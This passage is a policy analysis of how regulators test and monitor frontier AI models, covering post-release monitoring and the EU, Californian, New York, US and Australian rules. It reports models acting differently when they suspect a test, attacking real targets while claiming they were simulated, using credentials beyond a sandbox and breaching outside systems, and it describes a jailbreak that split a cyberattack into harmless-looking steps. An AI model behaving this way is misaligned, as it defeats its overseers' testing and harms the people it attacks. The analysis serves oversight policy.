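Even if METR's team could stop a launch, it would miss some dangers that depend on how people use a model after release. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) argues from the case of Claude Mythos Preview that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring live usage data, handling incidents well and requiring developers to renew their authorisation periodically. Most of this is post-deployment monitoring, which means observing a released model through its outputs, users, incidents and records.

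### Why tests miss things

Monitoring after release can show rare failures that testing is likely to miss, partly because a released service handles far more conversations than testers can run. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01). A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 of them daily.

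Testers also have to guess what people will try. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what they connect it to. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small steps that looked harmless and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. A tester could have tried the same trick, but it is one of a great many they would have to try.

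New tools can change what a model can do after it has been tested. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older article from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that extra software around a model could give it dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking. A customer who connects a chatbot to a company's email and payment systems may create a combination that nobody has tested.

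Developers change safeguards too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company released on 9 November under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply to use Mythos, whose safeguards are looser. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards are still as strong as the previous model's. If so, the extra requests that now get through should be mostly harmless. Customers and attackers will test that claim much more thoroughly than Anthropic could before release.

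Outside testers may also have to work from an early snapshot, as METR (2026) did for its observations on Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September, 47 days before release. Some testers say they now get far less time with models before launch, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Some harms take longer to develop than any test lasts. A tester who poses as a lonely user for an afternoon can check whether a chatbot encourages them to see their friends, but not whether a real user will have stopped seeing friends after six months of nightly conversations. Simpler problems can also get through testing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the new version three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's test results had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something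 was slightly off.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, the test results will make it look safer than it is.

The 2026 evidence shows that this suspicion is common. IST notes that Anthropic found Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. When UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models in Anthropic's own tests, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

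The 29% and 96% come from different tests, so they don't show that awareness more than tripled. The 96% also counts every case in which the model thought a test was possible, even if it thought one unlikely. It was in an alignment evaluation, so the suspicion was correct. It would be more useful to compare the 96% with how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If it nearly always does, its behaviour in tests may be a better guide to its behaviour in real work than the 96% suggests.

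Anthropic also looked for effects on behaviour by examining the model's internal workings. An AI judge reviewed the findings and concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

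Worse behaviour is a real possibility. AISI recreated its July incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software, in a series of simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

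Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software, to see whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec. Better training could explain most of that fall, but greater suspicion of being tested could explain some of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two explains the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5. When AISI simulated models doing safety research inside an AI company, it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test.

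Records of real use could help settle such disagreements by showing whether Mythos 5.2 oversteps its limits about as often in customers' work as it did in the sandbox. If it does so much more often, the test was misleading, and Anthropic would have reason to distrust similar results for its next model.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

AISI's Zero Energy test showed that a model could break into a carefully defended network, but not how many criminals would use AI or whom they would attack. Evidence on those two questions comes mainly from victims, and it arrived slowly in autumn 2026.

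On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software fixes had "not yet been observed". Six weeks later, experts had still not observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements are about slightly different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But the public learned of the rise about two months or more after it began.

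According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors reported attacks that used software originally designed to help defenders test their own systems. AI agents run this software, and attackers run the agents on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

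The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Testers who checked only for new capabilities might therefore have rated them a minor concern. The danger came from how many people used the tools, which nobody could have measured before release.

The NCSC's evidence has limits too. The attacks are noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect, but quieter tools might not show up in the reports. Some of the rise may reflect organisations looking harder for AI after the summer's incidents. Victims may not know which company's model attacked them, as Hugging Face did not, so the NCSC can't always tell a developer to fix its product.

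### Where the evidence comes from

Regulators and researchers learn about released models mainly from incident reports, misuse reports, usage data and direct access for researchers.

Victims and companies file incident reports after something goes wrong. Reports can come long after the event because someone first has to notice it, as when Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in. They usually intrude little on privacy, since a report can describe an attack without naming the people whose data the attacker took, though investigators may need more detail. Harms that build up gradually rarely produce a report, since someone who has become dependent on a chatbot, for example, may not think of it as an incident.

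Developers publish misuse reports on some of the customers they catch breaking their rules. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. To find such cases, a company or its software has to read what customers write. Each company sees only the part of an attack that uses its own model, so a criminal who plans with one company's model and writes code with another's may look harmless to both. Illegal resellers make the problem worse because the developer sees the reseller's account, not the person using it.

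Usage data (records of what people ask and how the model responds) can be available almost immediately. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that meant roughly 1.2 million people. No test before release could have produced that number. But the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or whether people who were already lonely used it more.

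Collecting usage data also intrudes most on users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, and may stop doing so if they think a regulator is reading. A regulator can reduce the intrusion by asking for totals instead of conversations, but it then has to rely on the company's method of counting. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no records of their conversations.

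Companies have far too many records for people to read. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for security incidents, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude did not read the other 98% or so. The method suited a search for models that had reached the internet, but it would be much less useful for finding emotional dependence, which leaves no such obvious trace.

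Developers such as Anthropic also use live AI monitors to stop a model before it causes harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI found this in its pre-deployment tests, so in this case testing gave an early warning about monitoring.

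Researcher access is the slowest of the four. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. They must apply to a national regulator and show that they can protect personal data, and the study itself then takes time. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a scheme for researchers who want data from regulated services. Researchers could use these schemes to ask questions that companies don't want to ask, such as whether heavy users of a chatbot become lonelier over a year. The schemes don't apply to developers that supply models to other businesses and run no covered service themselves.

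Ofcom's information notices are much better suited to monitoring after release than to week 3 of the eight-week example, because the provider of a regulated chatbot by then has complaints and safeguard records that Ofcom can demand.

### Open-weight models

Monitoring is useful largely because a developer can act on the results. It can ban an account, tighten a safeguard or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its update to GPT-4o. A developer that has published a model's weights can take none of these steps with copies others have downloaded. It also receives no usage data from those copies, so there may be no single service for a regulator to monitor.

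Users can also remove the safeguards. CFG reports that researchers did this with a small amount of further training, and that it could cost as little as $200. Anyone testing an open-weight model before release should therefore assume that some users will have a version that refuses nothing, and should do the same further training to see what that version can do.

If the tester misses a dangerous ability, nobody can repair the mistake afterwards. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. Websites can stop hosting the original and cloud companies can refuse to run it, which would make it harder to find and more expensive to use. Defenders can fix the weaknesses it exploits, and the NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. These steps would help much less against a model that could guide someone through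 making a biological weapon.

CFG also cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as a warning that a company may lose control of its weights. A stolen model is much like an open-weight one, except that the company may not know that others have it.

Open release makes outside research easier because anyone with enough computing power can study and test the weights for years without the developer's permission. If a closed model with similar abilities is already on sale, records of its misuse may also give a regulator some warning of what people might do with the open one. Monitoring closed models can therefore improve pre-release checks on open models.

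### Which evidence comes first

The table sorts the main risks by where evidence is likely to appear first.

| Risk | First evidence | Who is likely to find it | What oversight at the other stage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research inside its developer | Before release | The company's researchers or embedded evaluators | Little, until a much stronger model appears |
| A model attacks outsiders during training or testing | Before release | The company or the victim | Whether the released version does the same |
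| Help with biological weapons | Before release | Expert testers | Signs of attempts in usage data |
| Ability to hack defended networks | Before release | Testers such as AISI | How often criminals use it, and against whom |
| Ways round safeguards | Both | Testers, then users and attackers | Each finds methods that the other missed |
| Misaligned behaviour | Both | Testers, then developers and users | Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use |
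| AI-assisted cybercrime on a large scale | After release | Victims and the NCSC | Whether a new model would make attacks easier |
| Emotional dependence | After release | Developers, researchers and families | Whether a model encourages it in short conversations |

For open-weight models, evidence may appear in the same order, but the last column is much less useful because nobody can use later findings to correct the released copies.

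The period before release can also be long. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In the eight-week example, a test in week 7 is nearly as late as monitoring in week 8 for the first two rows of the table.

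Biology is the hardest case for relying mainly on monitoring. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but was not convinced that such exercises would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. That is a good reason to improve the tests rather than wait for evidence from use, since the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

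For most of the other risks, testing and monitoring complement each other. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Findings from one stage can improve another, as when AISI turned its July incident into simulations it could run on other models. A staged release combines testing and monitoring more directly. A developer first gives a model to a few organisations, watches what happens and decides whether to release it more widely, while it can still withdraw access.

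Monitoring and pre-release testing can still compete for money and staff. An expert who spends a month reading incident reports can't spend that month building a new cyber range. A developer might also use its monitoring to justify shorter tests before a launch, which could be a reasonable trade for a closed model with modest abilities but would be a bad one for an open-weight model.

Ofcom would see only part of the evidence even after release. Victims of hacking report to the NCSC or the police, and the Online Safety Act imposes no duty aimed at emotional dependence in adults.

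## Laws written for frontier developers

Some newer laws apply to the company that trains a frontier model, whether or not it runs an online service. They can cover Company B, and they address dangers such as hacking and loss of control as well as harmful content. The EU's AI Act gives officials the most power. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement, though it has also used export controls to make one company withdraw its models. Australia announced a plan for a new regulator in November 2026.

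### A trigger that works during training

The EU and California both set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). California's threshold is 10^26. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a well-designed small model can outperform an inefficient large one. But a company can measure it easily, even before the model is finished.

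Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days at a steady speed and uses 5 × 10^26 operations in total. The model passes the EU threshold on day 2 and the Californian one on day 20.

Article 52, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or the company learns that it will. The latest possible date in this example is day 16, 12 weeks before training ends, but the company should notify earlier. According to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the Act, companies plan training carefully and reserve computing power in advance. So a company that has booked enough chips for the whole run knows before day 1 that it will pass 10^25.

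This solves a problem Ofcom would have in week 3, when it might not know that a new model existed. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it reveals little else. At that stage the company itself may not know what the model will be able to do. The company can also argue that the model is harmless despite its size, which the Commission can accept or reject. If a company fails to notify, or a smaller model looks dangerous, the Commission can itself designate the model.

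Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has started.

### What the European Commission can demand and test

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces them, could not do so until 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change that date. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address, including cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,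 radiological and nuclear incidents. Because cyberattacks are on the list, the AI Office would not have Ofcom's difficulty in justifying questions about hacking.

Under Article 91, which Springlex reproduces, the Commission can start by requesting the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request to the company must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

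The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what that access can include. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. It can also ask for everything the company's own employees can use. The company is legally required to provide this access, which is at least as much as METR's team receives at Anthropic.

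The company also can't impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. AISI's Zero Energy test depended on OpenAI agreeing to provide models with their cyber safeguards off, whereas the Commission could require such a version. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

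The AI Office can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it may have trouble finding suitable ones. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any of the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements to work inside frontier companies. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a company or a critic could most easily question the independence of the people who know these models best.

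### The Commission's power to stop a launch

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But a fine would come too late to affect a launch. The company has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, which is three of the seven weeks of internal use in the eight-week example.

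The Commission can act faster through interim measures, which the implementing regulation lets it order before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This is the only power in any of these laws that was written to block the launch of a frontier model. The Commission can use it only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if there is prima facie evidence that the company has broken the Act.

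That second condition could be hard to meet. Suppose the AI Office finds in week 6 that a model is very good at hacking. The Commission would still need evidence that the company had failed in a duty, such as its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because having a dangerous ability is not itself a breach. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026) argues that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk, so the company largely decides what is acceptable. Under the Code of Practice, which most large developers have signed to show that they comply, companies define their own risk levels and criteria for accepting a risk. As with TikTok Lite, the Commission would have a much easier case against a company that had skipped its assessment.

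A company might also challenge the interim power itself. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures after an evaluation or to secure compliance, but the interim power appears in an implementing regulation that the Commission adopted later. A court could decide that the Commission went further than the Act allows.

The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. This is a sensible way to treat companies that cooperate, but an eight-week dialogue would end too late for the Commission to prevent a release. The office is also short of staff. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small, and cited a recommendation from the think tank Pour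 Demain that it should have at least 160 staff by 2030.

The Commission receives much of its unrequested information when a model launches. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them before first placing them on the EU market, though they can use their own staff, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). Companies that have signed the Code then give the AI Office a Model Report with detailed test results and descriptions of the model's abilities. This report is due when they place the model on the market, even if their employees started using it earlier.

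The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had not signed when Christoph wrote. The Commission has said that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

### Whether the AI Act covers purely internal use

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules apply to a model that its developer never releases. The answer affects whether the rules cover research prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

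Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use internally for real work, though they accept that the boundaries are untested. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU, including those it supplies for its own use. A model becomes part of a system when the company connects it to tools and infrastructure, as it must before staff can do much with it. Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the law should treat the model as placed on the market.

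The privacy professionals' association IAPP argues in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before that release. The provision on whom the Act covers mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

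Recital 97 supports both sides. It excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That exclusion would cover a model that summarises the finance department's invoices, but would less easily cover one that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model, because that product depends on its work. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding by themselves.

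The Act more plausibly covers a model that staff rely on every day than one that the company is still testing. In the eight-week example, it could plausibly apply from week 1, when staff begin using the model for real work. But OpenAI's prototype was taking a hacking test when it broke into Hugging Face, and a company could reasonably call that testing or development. The Code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of becoming aware of them, but only for models that the Act already covers. A company that disputed the Act's coverage could therefore also dispute the duty to report.

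Location adds another difficulty, because the company can argue that it has not put anything into service in the EU if only staff in California use the model. That argument would be much weaker if an engineer in its Dublin office also used the model.

The dispute matters less for a model that the company plans to sell in Europe. The Commission tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it clearly expects to hear about them before launch. A company that wants to sell in the EU in week 8 also has good reason to answer the AI Office's questions in week 3.

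### California and New York

SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. They must review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or to use one "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

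These duties would give Californian officials some knowledge of a model that a company never released. But the law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that judged its model capable of stealing data from a few firms would not have to summarise that risk.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, only if they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably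 have had to report it to California only if the models had deceived the company in that sense. If most of the incidents of 2026 fall outside the definition, the 15-day deadline would have little effect.

SB 53 doesn't give California the power to test a model or delay its launch. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is tiny for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. Officials have no independent way to check developers' summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test results.

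Employees may be the best check on large developers, which must provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who assess or manage critical safety risks. Anyone who makes a report must receive monthly updates on the investigation. These employees might know that a summary had left out a worrying test, but they would still have to recognise that the omission mattered and be willing to risk their careers, even with legal protection.

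New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Kwon and Casper analysed the agreed text in January and found it nearly identical to SB 53, with the same undefined word "extensively" and the same quarterly summaries. The main addition is a register of large developers, which must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. Officials will therefore know which companies to question, but not which models those companies are using. The Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but the Act has no equivalent to California's whistleblower protections. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

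As Just Security notes, neither state requires companies to reduce risks by any particular amount or lets officials halt a deployment.

### The US federal government

The US federal government once had a rule much closer to the EU's early notice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs and share safety information with the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department never put the regulation into effect.

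In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a voluntary framework under which the government gets access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice, since a company that knows the government can force a withdrawal has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" test.

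So the US government, which has no frontier safety statute, has used export controls to do something that California can't do under SB 53. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and people. They are a poor substitute for a safety standard because a developer can't look up what its model must do to pass, and outsiders can't judge whether the government treated two companies alike. In November, The Information reported under the headline *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not say how the framework works.

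The framework also counts backwards from a release, so it never applies to a model that a company keeps for itself.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have given the Department of Energy much stronger powers, including the power to ask developers for their code, training data and model weights. Even this bill had a gap for internal use. Its main sanction was a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defined "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could refuse to take part and keep using its model internally for years. The department would probably not find out unless an employee told it.

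### Australia's response to a breach during training

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model, a prototype, bypassed its safeguards during training, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government months later. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, considered the effect on government systems minor but called both the delay and the access "completely unacceptable", according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

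On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that Australia would legislate for a new regulator. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the main duties for frontier companies operating in the country. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly tell the government about incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

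The plan covers development as well as deployment, which makes sense after a breach by a model in training, but it is not yet law. In *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027*, Sinha and Maguire (2026) reported in July that Albanese planned to introduce legislation on national AI standards early in 2027. The announcement did not mention a power to delay a release. It is also unclear how the duties would apply to a company that trains its models abroad and has only a sales office in Sydney, although such a company could easily cause another breach like June's. Australia has some of the expertise it would need, since its AI Safety Institute has begun testing frontier systems, according to a July page from the Attorney-General's Department.

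The table compares the five sets of rules.

| Rules | Trigger | Information owed | Main deadlines | Right to test | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | More than 10^25 operations in training | Notice of the model, a detailed report, incidents | Notice within two weeks; report at market placement | Yes | Yes, in the EU, if the company appears to have broken the Act |
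| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Public framework and launch report, confidential summaries of internal risk, incidents | Summaries usually every three months; incidents within 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California, with a link to New York | Much as in California, plus registration | Incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
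| US federal framework | A planned release | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Only if the company agrees | None in the framework, but export controls forced one withdrawal |
| Australia's plan | A frontier company operating in Australia | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents | Rapid notice of incidents | Yes, by independent evaluators | None announced |

### Three gaps in the laws

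Kwon and Casper identified three ways internal use could escape the laws of 2025. They wrote in January 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act or had adopted its rules on access, so some of the legal situation they described has changed.

Unclear scope remains a problem almost everywhere. One example is the EU dispute over internal use. Another is California, where it is not clear exactly when use becomes "extensive". That might depend on how many employees use the model, how long they have used it or how much the company relies on the results. If 50 engineers try a model for a fortnight, one company might call that a trial and another extensive use.

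A law could avoid this argument by setting a numerical threshold, such as the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally. Kwon and Casper suggest this as one option, and note that such a threshold would be harder to evade but might not track danger closely. A model that summarises millions of documents would exceed it quickly, while one that attacked a power company for a single afternoon might never reach it. The law could instead apply when a model does certain things, such as working with reduced safeguards or on sensitive systems. That would track the risk more closely, but regulators would usually have to rely on the company to report it.

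The laws also tend to require assessments at fixed points, while companies change their internal models continuously. The Code does better than the state laws because it requires new evaluations during a model's life when, for example, the model gets more computing power or access to more tools. For a marketed model, the company must also update its report if the reasons it gave for considering the model safe no longer hold. But the company decides whether a change is "material", so it may never reassess a model that it retrains slightly every day. California avoids this problem by setting a regular interval for summaries, but a summary may be up to three months old. The Commission's new access rules don't require more frequent assessments.

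The EU has improved most in giving regulators independent information. In January, Kwon and Casper said that European officials would see a company's general safety framework and any serious incidents, but not the abilities of a model used only internally. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand employee-level access where the Act applies. People who work with AI developers can also report violations to it through a secure channel.

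The office still needs someone to give it a reason to look. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem: a regulator needs information to show that a company falls within its powers, but it can compel that information only after showing that the company does. The notice under Article 52 largely solves this problem for models that a company plans to sell in the EU. New York's register will solve only part of it, and SB 53 has no similar provision.

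### Reports on internal risk

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, has proposed a way to make company reports more useful without changing the law. Its guide by Maheshwari and colleagues recommends that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, making the case that the model is safe to use. In the eight-week example, the developer would write this report in week 1. Under SB 53 alone, the summary could arrive weeks later, depending on when it was due.

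The guide sets one standard for reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, so a company wouldn't have to write three documents. The report can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Maheshwari and colleagues list indicators it should include on insider threats and other dangers. They think most of the insider indicators should go to regulators in confidence, not into a public summary. This seems right, since a public account of which employees can copy a model's weights would help someone steal them.

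A report in week 1 would give officials something specific to question. For example, if the company reported that the model had no internet access, the AI Office could ask how the company had checked. Anthropic wrongly believed that its models had no internet access in some of its own tests, and a reader of such a report would have had no more reason to doubt the claim than the company did. The guide can make a company's account more complete, but someone with access to the systems still has to check its accuracy.

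The recommendation also lets the company decide when a model is "substantially" more capable, so a regulator might want reports at regular intervals as well.

### The eight weeks under three sets of rules

Suppose the developer in the eight-week example is a large American company that trains its model in California, takes part in the US framework, has signed the EU Code and plans to sell the model in Europe. The table shows what each authority would know at each point without making a special request.

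| Authority | Week 0: training ends | Week 3: internal use | Week 8: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | That the model exists and has passed the threshold; the company's general safety framework | The same, plus any serious incident that the company has found and reported | Detailed results on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards |
| California | The company's public framework, but perhaps nothing about this model | Possibly a summary of risks from internal use; any incident that meets the definition | The public launch report |
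| US federal agencies | Only what the company volunteers | Nothing under the framework until late in the week, then possibly access to the model | The results of any tests they have run |

What California knows about this model depends partly on when a summary happens to fall due. If summaries fall due every 13 weeks, on dates unrelated to this model, there is about a 15% chance (2/13) that one falls due in the first two weeks of internal use and about a 54% chance (7/13) that one falls due before release. Even then, the summary would cover only the assessments the company had already made.

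The US government's 30 days begin on the sixth day of week 3, when staff have already been using the model for more than two weeks. That leaves enough time for a test like Zero Energy. If the test went badly, officials could ask the company to wait, and the events of June would give it reason to listen.

The Commission has the earliest warning. If training took 100 days, as in the earlier calculation, it would have heard of the model about 20 weeks before release. In that time it could ask what tests the company planned, choose its experts and have a request for access ready for week 1. The company might object that the Act doesn't apply until it places the model on the market. The Commission would then have to decide whether to dispute this or wait for week 8.

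If the company decided in week 7 to keep the model for its own use, the Commission would not receive the Model Report, and there would be no release to prepare for under the US framework. California would not get a launch report, but the company would still have to send it summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Of the three, California's law would most clearly continue to apply, although it is the weakest on testing and stopping a model.

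## Redesigning existing powers or building a separate regime

Britain has no law like the EU's AI Act, although its politicians have discussed one since the first AI safety summit in November 2023. At that summit, developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found the following year that the new AI Safety Institute, now AISI, could not get access to some of those models. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused.

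Labour promised at the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, said the party would work to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, according to the campaign group ControlAI. No such law followed. By April 2026 Narayan was telling Parliament that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to gather evidence of the risks.

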